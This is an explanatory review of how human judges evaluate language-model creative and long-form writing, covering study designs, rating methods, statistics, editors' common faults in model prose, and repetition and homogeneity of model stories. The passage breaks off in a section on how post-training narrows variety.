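# Human evaluation of creative and long-form writing by language models

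## How is a model's writing put before human judges?

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Users steer a model with a prompt, which is the instruction and any sample texts they give it before it starts to write. People now use these models to write stories, essays, articles and whole books, and researchers want to know how good the results are. A computer can check a sum or a piece of code, but a short story has no answer key, so researchers ask people to read the text and record their judgements, usually alongside something a person wrote.

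After a model's first training and before its release as a product, developers put it through post-training. They show it example answers, then adjust it using feedback from people or other programs on which answers are better. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) compared copies of one small model, OLMo 3 7B, saved at successive points in post-training. They left out the copy from before post-training because it did not write coherent stories and kept exceeding the word limit. The writing that judges see is therefore nearly always post-trained, and human taste has already partly shaped it. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) explain in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* that the most common feedback is a choice between two model outputs. This is also one of the most common ways to test the finished model.

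Creative writing covers more than fiction in this research. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) takes its creative-writing portion from a collection of judged text pairs that spans 51 genres, including poetry, scripts, promotional copy and functional documents. The studies with the most careful human judging mostly cover literary fiction and creative non-fiction, such as personal essays and travel writing.

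Researchers have not agreed on how long a text must be to count as long-form. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) starts book length at 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 English words, and treats human judging at that length as impractical. Human judges have mostly read much shorter texts. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) used short stories of about 1,400 words. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used 450-word excerpts, partly because an excerpt isolates the voice and quality that a writer must sustain in any longer work, and partly because models of the time could not keep a plot coherent over thousands of words. An excerpt that short can show voice and prose quality, but it gives very little evidence of whether a longer work stays consistent from chapter to chapter.

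### Setting up a study

Researchers first need tasks that both a person and a model can attempt. One method is to derive the tasks from published writing. *Art or Artifice?* reduced 12 stories from *The New Yorker* to one-sentence plots and had three models each write a story from every plot. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* turned published paragraphs into 1,057 writing instructions. With this method, the human text already exists, and a shared plot lets judges compare how the story is told rather than the idea. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because the magazine author chose what to write and the model worked from someone else's summary.

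Another approach is to give the human writers and the models the same brief. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, 28 writers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the standard American graduate degree in creative writing, imitated 50 well-known authors. For each author, the writers got 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a specification of the content. Three models from 2024 got the same material in their input, a method called in-context prompting. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. It matters a good deal which condition a result comes from, but headlines tend to leave this out.

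Researchers also try to match length, because readers can mistake longer text for better text. The models in *Art or Artifice?* wrote stories 20 to 50% shorter than the prompt requested, so the researchers had them expand each draft, up to 20 times, until it was within 200 words of its human counterpart. This reduces the difference in length but may be unfair to the models in another way, since repeated expansion could cause some of the padding that judges penalize.

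The researchers then run a blind evaluation, in which judges don't know who wrote each text. Good studies also shuffle the order of the texts, so that a judge's habit of picking the left-hand one doesn't favour either the model or the human writer. Published human texts need extra care, since a judge may have read them. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues checked that their judges did not know the stories, told them not to use search engines, and did not reveal that each set of four included one human story.

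Judges fall roughly into two groups, experts and general readers. Experts are editors, published authors, or people who hold or are studying for an MFA. General readers have no professional training in writing and usually come from online recruitment sites. Some papers use "expert" more loosely. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), the experts were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience. Some general readers use a chatbot to do the judging for them. To prevent this, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* required two or three sentences of reasons for every choice, ran those reasons through a detector of machine-written text, and excluded anyone who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison.

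Researchers also need to plan who reads which text when no judge can read everything. *A Confederacy of Models* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2023) used ten volunteers to judge 65 stories by 12 models and five human writers. It split the stories into five groups of 13, each with one story per model and one by a person, and assigned two judges to each group. Each judge therefore scored every model exactly once, so a generous judge raised all the models' scores alike.

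### Six ways of asking

Suppose a model produced this passage:

> Ruth wound her father's watch and set it ticking on the kitchen table. The silence was deafening, and she understood at last that grief, like time, waits for no one.

The passage contains a stock phrase, another extended into a moral, and a small contradiction, since a ticking watch breaks a silence. How much of this shows up in the data depends on what the judges are asked.

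On a rating scale, a judge gives a text a number for one quality, such as 4 out of 5 for clarity. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people scored 100 responses on five such scales, which gave up to 300 ratings per quality. Ratings record how strong a text is on each quality, so they can distinguish a clear but stale text from an original but muddled one. Ratings don't show which words lowered the score. Judges also use the scales differently, so one may give a 3 where another gives a 4, and ratings from different studies are hard to compare. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) pooled five sets of judgements that used 5-point, 7-point and 10-point scales and a yes/no checklist. To make them comparable, it rescaled each reader's scores so that the reader's lowest score became 0 and the highest became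 1.

In a yes/no test, judges answer questions about the passage instead of giving it a number. This passage would fail a question about whether it is free of clichés, but might pass one about whether the setting feels real to the senses, because of the watch. *Art or Artifice?* uses fourteen such questions, each answered with a written reason, and scores a story by the number it passes. The total is needed because a single answer can't show degree, since one stale phrase and twenty would both get a "no".

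In a pairwise comparison, a judge reads two texts and picks the better one. The method is quick, and judges don't have to decide what a score of 3 means, but it records only which text won. Chakrabarty and colleagues, in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, object that such comparisons are opaque. Two texts can differ in many ways, and both can be bad, yet in the usual training set-up the judge cannot reject both. A graded choice reduces these problems a little. The study of incremental instructions also had annotators rate 30 pairs on a five-level preference scale, once for overall quality and once for how well each text followed its instructions.

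The wording of a pairwise question can change the answer. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study of how models reuse the same few character names, three annotators judged which story in each pair was more creative, which they would rather read, and which had the more natural names. The only statistically significant preference was on the "rather read" question, where stories written with an AI reviewer beat the plain model's in 8 of 9 decided pairs. The other two questions gave no clear winner for that comparison. With this many questions and so few pairs, the one significant result could easily be luck.

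In span annotation, the judge marks the words that go wrong and names the fault. Here "The silence was deafening" would be labelled a cliché, the remark about grief might be labelled a cliché or needless explanation, and an attentive judge would mark "ticking" as contradicting "silence". *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to news articles and short answers to search queries. The researchers based their list of faults in slop, or poor machine-made text, on a survey of 19 specialists in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy. Five professional copy-editors read each text in full, said whether they thought it was slop, and then marked spans. They met after a trial round on the same 20 texts and found that most of their disagreements were about procedure, such as whether to mark every fault or just the worst ones, and whether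 "fluency" meant natural language or correct grammar. Three of the five went on to the full set. They largely marked the same stretches, even though their overall yes/no verdicts agreed hardly better than chance.

Marked spans show where a text fails and how, but they capture omissions poorly. When a character never wants anything, for example, the judge has no passage to mark.

In an editing task, the judge repairs the text. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* had 18 writers select a stretch, rewrite it, label the fault with one of seven names, and score the paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. They made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs, an average of about 7.6 each. An editor might cut Ruth's second sentence, label the cut "unnecessary exposition", and raise the score from 4 to 7. Of the six, this task gives the richest record, because it shows what a better version would look like.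 Its main weakness is that editors give the second score to their own work. The researchers partly addressed this by having experts compare the versions separately, and these experts largely preferred text that other experts had edited. Editing single paragraphs also cannot move a scene or change an ending.

In the remaining method, the judge ignores quality, reads a reference text and chooses which of two others is closer to it. If the reference were "All night after the funeral, Tom left his mother's radio on", and the choices were Ruth's passage and one about a woman who pawns a watch to buy a train ticket, the judge would probably choose Ruth's, because in both texts a bereaved child keeps a parent's belongings making noise. Her clichés would not affect the choice. D K and Hatzel used such triplets to study homogeneity, the likeness among many texts that may each read well alone. They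 argue that annotators find this task easier than scoring creativity and depend less on the guidelines. If judges repeatedly choose another model's story as the closest to one model's story, the models are telling similar stories.

But "closer" can mean several things. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), D K and Hatzel meant closer in narrative. Readers saw a human-written continuation of a story and chose which of two others drew a more similar reaction from them. They were told not to simply pick the funnier or more suspenseful one. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, judges saw a passage by the original author beside each pair and chose the text that better caught that author's style, which a good parody might also do.

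### From choices to a result

If judges compare a model's texts with human texts 100 times and pick the model's 60 times, the model's win rate is 60% and its odds of winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Another 100 choices would probably give a different figure, and a 95% interval gives a sense of how far chance alone could move it. The interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction. Here the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, so the interval is 60% plus or minus 9.6 points, or about 50.4% to 69.6%, which only just excludes an even split. With the same win rate over 1,000 choices, the interval would be about 57% to 63%.

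*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* reports odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one. In the example, that is 1.5 divided by 0.67, or 2.25, which is the square of the simple odds. The paper's ratio of 1.87 for MFA judges comparing the quality of fine-tuned and human excerpts therefore corresponds to a win rate of 58%, rather than the 65% a reader would get by treating 1.87 as simple odds.

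The interval above also assumes 100 independent choices, which studies rarely have. If five judges make 20 choices each, a judge's dislike of similes can affect all 20, so the later choices add less information than the first. A standard correction divides the number of choices by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices per judge and ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same judge. With m = 20 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9. The 100 choices then carry as much information as about 34 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 44% to 76%, which includes a tie.

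For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers each judged 60 pairs, so the 420 overall preferences reflect the tastes of only seven people. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty and colleagues grouped each reader's choices when computing standard errors, which accounts for repeated judgements by the same reader but not for repeated judgements of the same excerpt. The 4,320 judgements in their fine-tuning condition concern just 30 model-written excerpts, one per author, so a few unusually good or bad ones could skew the pooled result. The paper's author-by-author breakdown therefore deserves as much attention as the pooled figure.

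*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* keeps only the creative-writing pairs for which at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner and the scores differed by at least one point. This suits a test that needs firm answers, but it discards close calls, which are common in literary taste. Marco and colleagues go further and object to averaging scores across readers, arguing that it treats real differences between them as noise.

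### The human baseline

Whether a model writes better or worse than humans depends on which humans it is compared with. If one panel gave a model's story 6 out of 10, a forum amateur's story 5, a writing student's 6 and a magazine author's 8, a study that compared the model only with the amateur would report that AI beats human writers. A study that used the student would report a tie, and one that used the magazine author would report a clear human win.

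Two of the experiments that Marco and colleagues compare used film synopses. In one, a small fine-tuned model built on BART, a design from 2020, beat average writers. In the other, GPT-4, a far more capable system, lost to the novelist Patricio Pron. The judges also changed, from 68 business students to six literary experts, so the two results cannot show how much the choice of human writers affected the outcome. In another study in the same comparison, lay readers preferred AI-generated poems to work by canonical poets, including Shakespeare, so using famous writers as the baseline does not guarantee a human win. A clean test would keep the model and the judges fixed and change only the human writers.

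Each human baseline also has its own quirks. D K and Hatzel took theirs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where amateurs post stories in reply to prompts. They kept only stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes, so the baseline represents amateurs' more popular work. They also kept only pairs of stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that the authors had little chance to borrow from each other. The MFA writers who imitated famous authors were skilled, but they had not trained to write in somebody else's voice. *A Confederacy of Models* used only five human stories, all by students, which is a small sample.

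Chakrabarty and colleagues, in *Art or Artifice?*, considered adding amateurs to their *New Yorker* authors but decided against it. "Amateur" was hard to define, the extra stories would have cost too much to collect and judge, and a recent study had estimated that 33 to 46% of crowd workers used language models for their tasks, so some of the "human" stories might have been written by a machine. The decision is understandable, but it means the study can measure how far the models of 2023 fell short of *The New Yorker* without showing how they compare with an ordinary person writing a story, which is the comparison that matters to most users.

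## What do professional writers and editors fault in the prose?

The best evidence comes from *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, in which 18 writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 model-written paragraphs and named the fault each edit repaired. The counts show how often each fault bothered the writers. All the paragraphs came from 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B), so the counts describe systems several generations behind those of late 2026.

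The paragraphs averaged 205 words. About three quarters were written from instructions based on fiction from *The New Yorker*, and the rest covered travel, food, personal essays and advice. Chakrabarty and colleagues had told the models to be original, to avoid clichés and ornamental language, and to aim for simplicity and subtext. The editors were therefore correcting faults that the models had been told to avoid.

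### Seven kinds of fault

Eight people with MFA training each edited 25 paragraphs and described every problem in their own words, producing about 1,600 edits and 50 different labels. Many labels meant the same thing. For example, one writer used "Show don't tell" for what another called "Unnecessary because implied". Two of the researchers separately grouped the labels, then compared and merged their groups until they had seven categories. They kept a category only if at least four of the eight writers had used a label from it, which excluded about 5% of the labels.

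In the table, the words in quotation marks come from the study, except in the last row, where the example is invented.

| Fault | What it means | Example | Share of edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Clumsy, wrong or unclear words | A sky that "seemed to hover" now "hovered" | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on sentences, or sentences that don't connect | One long sentence about a drunk friend becomes several, including "He laughed more loudly" | 20% |
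| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | Telling readers what they know or could work out | In a passage about dumpling dinners, the editor deletes "each bite narrating a history of resilience and hope" | 18% |
| Cliché | A phrase or image that overuse has worn out | A woman's mind is "a whirlpool of restless thoughts"; the editor makes her "unable to sleep" | 17% |
| Purple prose | Ornate language that draws attention to itself | A mother's sobs leave "a residue of weary resilience"; the editor writes "She cried without relief" | 17% for this and the next two together |
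| Lack of specificity and detail | Generalities where a concrete fact belongs | A doctor's disgrace begins with "whispered concerns"; the editor opens with the sprains and headaches he was good at treating | |
| Tense inconsistency | Slipping between past and present | "She opened the letter and reads it" | |

The writers could choose "Other" and name a new fault, but they did this only 10 times. That suggests the list covers most of what goes wrong inside a paragraph. However, the writers had studied the seven categories with examples beforehand, and people tend to choose from the options they are given. The writers sometimes used the labels loosely. For example, the paper's example of tense inconsistency changes "began to drift" to "drifted", but both are past tense.

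When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, on average about 57% of the characters that one writer marked were also marked by another. The figure dropped to 23% when the label had to match as well. All three objected to numbers glaring back "like an unsolvable riddle", but two called it a cliché and the third called it needless exposition. Both labels are reasonable, since a stock comparison often explains something the reader has already grasped. The editors agreed fairly well on where the prose went wrong but less on what was wrong with it, so the percentages for each fault are only rough.

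Most edits were small. Writers replaced one stretch of words with another in 74% of edits, deleted text in 18%, and inserted substantial new material in only 8%. Paragraphs that editors rated higher had fewer awkward phrases and clichés than lower-rated ones, but nearly as much needless exposition and missing detail.

The writers rated the three models about equally. After editing a paragraph, they scored the original out of 10 without knowing which model had produced it. Some scored much more harshly than others (one writer's median was 7 and another's was 2), so the researchers put all the scores on a common scale. On non-fiction, GPT-4o and Claude averaged 5.2 and Llama 5.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. On fiction the average was 4.5. The models also had a similar mix of faults, though GPT-4o wrote slightly more purple prose and Llama slightly more needless exposition.

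Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the models are alike because their developers trained them on many of the same books and bought human feedback from the same company, Scale AI. They did not test this. Each model answered a different third of the instructions, so the editors never compared two models' attempts at the same task. The result rules out a large gap between these three models, but not a small one.

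### A dinner at Miyako's

In the paper's main worked example, the instruction is to describe eating at a restaurant called Miyako's and how the narrator and her father get on with the chef. The model begins with the two of them stepping inside, "where the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks". Chef Yamamoto then greets them with a nod, "his eyes twinkling beneath a stern brow", and silently acknowledges that they are regulars.

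The editor cut the hum, the chopsticks and the twinkling eyes. In place of the sounds, the narrator now says that this is their father-daughter dinner. The editor kept the nod and added the narrator's explanation that they have been doing this for two years, since her mother died and she became "the only woman in my father's life".

The deleted details are only superficially specific. Chopsticks clink in any Japanese restaurant, and a stern man with twinkling eyes is a stock kindly character. The same words could describe another family and another chef. The two years and the mother's death are particular to these people, and they change how the rest reads. Dinner every other Thursday becomes something the two of them have held on to since she died, and the chef who nods has watched them do it.

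The added sentence is exposition too, and a strict editor might call the last part blunt. But it tells the reader something that nothing else in the paragraph implies, whereas the exposition that editors cut mostly repeats what is already there. The editor also made up the dead mother, whom the instruction doesn't mention. That is fine in fiction, but someone who asked a model to write up a real dinner would have to supply that fact. Otherwise, the model could only make one up or fall back on chopsticks.

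### Are the edited versions better?

To check whether the edits helped, the researchers showed judges three unlabeled versions of the same paragraph in random order: the model's original, a writer's edit, and the same model's edit. To make its edit, the model picked out faulty passages, using a few of the writers' edits as a guide, and then rewrote each passage using 25 examples of how writers had fixed that kind of fault. The judges were 12 of the 18 writers, and none of them saw a paragraph they had already worked on. Three judges ranked each of 200 sets, which gave 600 rankings.

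The writers' edits ranked best, averaging about 1.5 on a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). The model's edits averaged 1.99 and the unedited paragraphs about 2.5. Judges put the writer's version first 65% of the time and the unedited one last 60% of the time. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.505 on a scale from 0 (no shared order) to 1 (identical rankings). If that is an average over the 200 sets, the agreement is weaker than 0.505 suggests, because three judges ranking at random would average 0.33.

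In half of the sets, the researchers told the model which passages the writers had marked. This made no difference to its average rank, so the model seems to be weaker at rewriting faulty prose than at finding it. It could simplify purple prose, but it did badly at adding detail. In one paragraph, a woman's irritation at a noise "slowly morphed into a strange, disconnected calm". The writer added the woman's thought that the noise at least meant somebody else was awake. The model added that the thumping was almost hypnotic and lulled her into a trance, which is just as vague.

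The ranking has two limits. The judges had spent up to two and a half months removing these faults, so they were likely to prefer text without them. The sets also left out the published paragraphs the instructions were based on, so the result shows that editing improved the models' prose but not how close it came to the prose in *The New Yorker*.

### Slop in news and search answers

Shaib and colleagues studied news articles and short answers to search queries, where it matters whether a paragraph is true and whether it answers the question. Their list of faults is broader than that of the fiction editors, who did not have to check either. To make it, Shaib and colleagues surveyed 19 specialists and sorted the answers into categories until further answers added no new ones. Nine specialists mentioned irrelevance, seven mentioned factual errors, and seven mentioned repetition.

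The final list has seven faults in three groups. The first group, usefulness, contains low density (many words with little content) and irrelevance. The second, information quality, contains factual error and bias. Bias here often means a missing point of view, as in a film review that gives the star rating and the budget but no opinion. The third, style, contains repetitive or formulaic structure, poor coherence and wrong tone. Tone faults include wordiness, needlessly difficult vocabulary and unnatural phrasing, such as "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry", an example from the annotators' guide.

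The five copy-editors in the trial round each had 15 to 30 years of experience. The three who continued marked 1,712 passages, 1,520 of them in the news articles. One marked nearly 13 passages per article and another fewer than four, so the totals depend heavily on who was reading. All three marked as irrelevant a passage about Roman physicians treating injured gladiators. They also all marked a quotation credited to the wrong person and an article that told readers twice about a "secret" code near a food's sell-by date.

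The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes/no outcome change with each input, to find which marked faults best predicted an editor's overall verdict of slop. All seven made that verdict more likely. Irrelevance was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.06, but low density and tone were so close, at 0.05 each, that the order means little. The strongest predictors differed more clearly by type of text. In search answers, which averaged about 55 words, they were factual errors and poor structure. In news articles they were incoherence, wrong tone, low density, irrelevance and bias.

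The three editors gave their overall verdict before marking any passages, so they may have marked some passages to justify a first impression that had other causes. Several faults to do with information predicted one editor's verdicts, and only low density predicted another's. For the third, no single fault was a statistically reliable predictor. The editors' verdicts also barely agreed, so the regression describes three people's habits more than a common standard. Low density comes closest to a shared complaint, and it is similar to the needless exposition that the fiction editors cut.

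### What scriptwriters told Google DeepMind

People who write for stage and screen had some of the same complaints. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes an app from Google DeepMind that drafts scripts from a plan of scenes and "beats", short passages in which something dramatic changes. The researchers consulted 42 people, including playwrights, screenwriters, producers, performers and academics. Twenty-five of them wrote with the app for up to 90 minutes and then discussed it in a group. At the time, the app ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

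Participants called the prose "generic", "corny" and "creative 101". One said the app did not understand irony or satire at all. Another had some success asking for writing in the manner of Samuel Beckett, but found it hard to stop the app from writing "expositionally". Requests for Brecht and Pinter failed. Before planning a story, the model listed well-known stories to avoid, a step meant to prevent this kind of writing. That may have helped the plots, but participants still found the sentences derivative.

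The writers liked the structure much better. One said the app was "not great at dialogue; it's really good at setting scenes". Several saw commercial value in the mainstream style, and one would have been "pretty happy with that as a first draft" from a human writer. Another borrowed some one-liners for a drag queen character. Mirowski and colleagues, who built the app, suspect their own definition of quality was part of the problem. They had tuned the app for consistency, but the experienced writers wanted surprise, and one asked for an "absurdity dial".

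These comments are useful because the writers explain their objections, but they don't come from a controlled test. Everyone knew that a machine had written the scripts, and nobody compared them with human scripts written to the same brief. The app's planning system also shaped the results, so the complaints can't all be attributed to the language model.

### What has changed in newer models

There is little direct evidence on the newest models. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence available up to 1 October 2026 on models from eight developers and found few comparable measurements of the latest releases. Most of the evidence it collected was first-hand accounts that people had chosen to post, often without the full prompt or output. Such accounts can show that a fault still occurs, but not how often.

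Some models' phrasing may have become less obscure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it said it had responded to complaints about opaque wording and jargon. Several users found the model's prose clearer than its predecessor's, and a journalist who compared it with ChatGPT thought its edits were less formulaic. Role-players described Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as fresher and less formulaic than they expected, although some of them had told it to avoid slop.

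Models still seem to over-explain. A Chinese reviewer asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to continue a popular-science article of roughly 2,000 characters, and it repeated its own explanations. The same model wrote fiction with more precise wording and less unnecessary description when given added writing instructions, but the change of task may also explain the difference. Another user found Astra's prose denser and more tiring than that of earlier GPT models, which may be a side effect of making answers shorter. Users of xAI's Grok 4.7 complained of strained metaphors and a forced rhythm. Stock sensory phrases such as "a shimmer of light" remain far more common in models' writing than in people's, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*.

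Models now draw a lot of criticism for denying one thing in order to assert another, as in "We do not sell products. We build experiences." The 2024 study has no separate category for this habit. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), named after the classical term for such self-correction, cites a large comparison of human and model writing, which found that models' style differs from people's, that the gap is wider in models tuned to follow instructions than in those without that tuning, and that making models larger doesn't close it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of the related phrase "X rather than Y" in research papers, cites a report that recent models use such contrasts more than earlier ones did. The editors in the 2024 study may have classed the habit as awkward phrasing, or it may have become more common since.

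Newer models don't always write better. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than the older GPT-4.5. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2's writing quality was "screwed up" by OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company knowingly gave up some writing quality for technical gains. Altman promised that later versions would write better.

Accounts of GPT-5.6 are mixed. Katie Parrott, a writer at the technology publication Every, found that it used style guides and sample texts better than Claude models did but still fell short of truly human-level prose. *GPT-5.6 dialogue behavior*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes an attempt to stop fictional characters from constantly correcting and picking apart each other's words. The prompt banned the habit in detail and asked for hesitation, changes of subject and unanswered questions. GPT-4.1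 and GPT-5 mostly complied, but the habit persisted in GPT-5.6. This is weak evidence, since one person tested one habit, but in this case the newer model followed a writing instruction less well than the older ones.

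## In what ways does model writing repeat itself?

Model writing can be repetitive in three ways. A text can repeat a point it has already explained. One model can give very similar stories to many different people, and models from different companies can produce the same kind of story. Readers can notice similarity between stories only by comparing several of them. The evidence on this similarity is stronger than the evidence on repetition within a text, because few people have judged long texts.

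### Within one text

Language models of around 2019 often continued an opening sensibly for a few sentences, then wrote the same phrase over and over. Ari Holtzman and colleagues analysed the problem in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). Always choosing the most probable next word makes the repetition worse, because a phrase that has just appeared becomes more likely to appear again. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), citing Holtzman, notes that human writing does not fall at the most probable end of a model's predictions. Most systems now draw the next word at random from the likelier candidates, which prevents most loops.

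Loops still occur, and *news-crawler-LM* (2026), a paper on extracting news articles from web pages, lists them as a known failure. In long texts they can start late. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) prints a 20-chapter story in which chapters 2 to 18 read normally, but chapter 19 loses its punctuation and turns into a string of uplifting abstractions ("showing resilience perseverance triumph"), and chapter 20 continues in the same way.

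Models built to write long texts also repeat themselves. *POLARIS* (2026) tested LongWriter-Zero, which wrote about 10,000 words whether the prompt called for 2,000 or 12,000, and repeated itself more the longer it went on. It also lost marks for stock language and padding, but the grader was another model, GPT-5.4. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) dropped several models that kept repeating themselves, stopping early or switching language in a trial. The rest wrote chapter by chapter to reach 6,500 to 9,400 words. Collections like this one therefore leave the worst cases out of the study.

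The usual complaint about stronger models is that they restate themselves, as in the GPT-6 Astra article that repeated its own explanations. Models also sometimes give two characters in a story the same name, which is a smaller form of repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* found this in 4.3% of the ordinary stories that named at least two characters.

### Across stories by one model

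Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four small models for 5,000 stories each, using five nearly identical requests such as "Tell me a story". The models were GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model OLMo 7B Thinking. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Across all 20,000 stories, 51.2% had a lighthouse and 48.1% had a keeper. A character named Elias appeared in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. At least one of 11 words (these five plus six occupations, such as clockmaker and librarian) appeared in 88.3%. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent English novels. Hamilton and Mimno saw similar behaviour with more detailed prompts and larger models, but these counts come from bare requests, which leave every choice to the model.

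*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* used a more demanding task. Twenty models wrote 44,782 stories in four languages, most of them built around five pictured objects in a fixed order. The researchers measured the chance that two characters, drawn at random from one model's stories, share a name:

SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of named characters and cᵢ is the number who have name i. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six have unique names, the result is (4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or 13%. The average across models was 7.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached 18.8%. The measure doesn't rely on a list of known overused names, so it also detects newly overused ones. The popularity of names among real people doesn't explain the pattern. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the French register.

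Whether two stories both have a character named Elias doesn't show whether their plots are alike. D K and Hatzel tested plot similarity directly in the triplet study, in which judges read a reference story and choose which of two others is closer to it. They told judges to weigh the theme, the order of events and the ending, and to ignore names, style and setting, so a shared lighthouse would not count as a similarity. In an example from their guidelines, a crew quarrels over rations on a long sea crossing and astronauts become friends on the way to Mars. Those stories are partly alike because isolation drives both.

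Ten models each wrote two stories for each of 44 Reddit prompts, and two people had already written one each. All three stories in a triplet answered the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain why two of them are closer. For the human part, the researchers drew 100 triplets from six of the models and the Reddit writers. One judge in India and one in Nigeria read each triplet, and they agreed on 86 of the 100. In 64 of the triplets, the choice bears on homogeneity:

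| Reference story by | Judges chose between | Triplets | Share of choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model | The same model's other story and a person's | 7 | Same model, 100% |
| A model | Another model's story and a person's | 28 | Other model, 91.1% |
| A model | The same model's other story and another model's | 18 | Same model, 88.9% |
| A person | A model's story and another person's | 11 | Model, 72.7% |

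The 100% is one of the weakest figures, since seven wins out of seven are compatible with a true rate of around 60%. The 88.9% is better supported, and it suggests that each model has plot habits distinct enough for a reader to pair two of its stories with each other rather than with another model's.

To go beyond 100 triplets, D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 reduce every story to its theme, events and outcome, and used a second program to measure how close the summaries were. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with each other. The researchers then ran it on 53,240 triplets from all ten models. When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the reference, the method usually chose that candidate. A rate of 50% would mean no tendency either way. For the larger models, the rate was almost always between 80% and 90%, though Kimi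 K2.5 was lower at 73.9%. For human stories, it was 30.8%.

The comparison slightly favors the human writers, because the two human stories came from different people while both model stories came from one model. A person who answered the same prompt twice might also repeat themselves. The difference still matters to readers, since a thousand people who ask one model for a story all get their stories from the same source. The objection also doesn't apply to comparisons between different models.

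### Across different models

The firmest human result in the triplet study comes from comparing a model's story with one by another model and one by a person. Both judges found the other model's story closer in 24 of the 28 triplets and the human story closer in one, and they disagreed on the other three. The automatic method gave a similar result on the full set, where the human story came out closer only 9.2% to 16.8% of the time, depending on the model. The gap was smaller, but still present, when the three stories answered different prompts.

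The last row of the table, where the reference is human, calls for more caution. The judges chose the model's story in 8 of 11 triplets, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. The claim that human stories resemble a model's more than each other's therefore rests mostly on the automatic judging. Counting only its most confident answers as a direct judge, GPT-5 judged a human story closer to another human story 6.8% of the time when the alternatives came from leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), 21.6% when they came from mid-sized open models, and 50% when they came from the small OLMo models.

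D K and Hatzel conclude that the larger models write something like an average story. Suppose human stories were points spread evenly around a circle and every model story were at the centre. Each human story would be closer to the model stories than to two thirds of the other human stories. Each model story could therefore resemble human fiction fairly well even if the model stories hardly varied as a group.

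*Echoes in AI* (2025) found that plot elements in stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3 kept recurring when the models wrote again, whereas human stories often contained plot turns that the models rarely or never produced. StoryScope, a 2026 study of how stories are told, also found that models told stories in a narrow range of ways. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, all 20 models used the same stock phrase to introduce a turn midway through a Spanish story.

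The pattern also appears in Chinese. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, report that several Chinese models write very similar plots when continuing the same web-fiction opening. They attribute this to the models' poor grasp of what each event does in a story. They tested that grasp by asking models to identify ten such events using a scheme of 34 labels they had just devised, and the best models were right 36% of the time. This is weak evidence for their explanation, since many novelists would also struggle with an unfamiliar labelling scheme and still write varied plots.

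### How post-training narrows variety

Hamilton and Mimno checked OLMo 3's published training data and found evidence against the obvious explanation that models copy what they have read. The 11 words are rare in its web text and in published novels, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contain any of them. "Elias" appears about 53 times per million words in those stories and 2,428 times per million in the stories the four models wrote.

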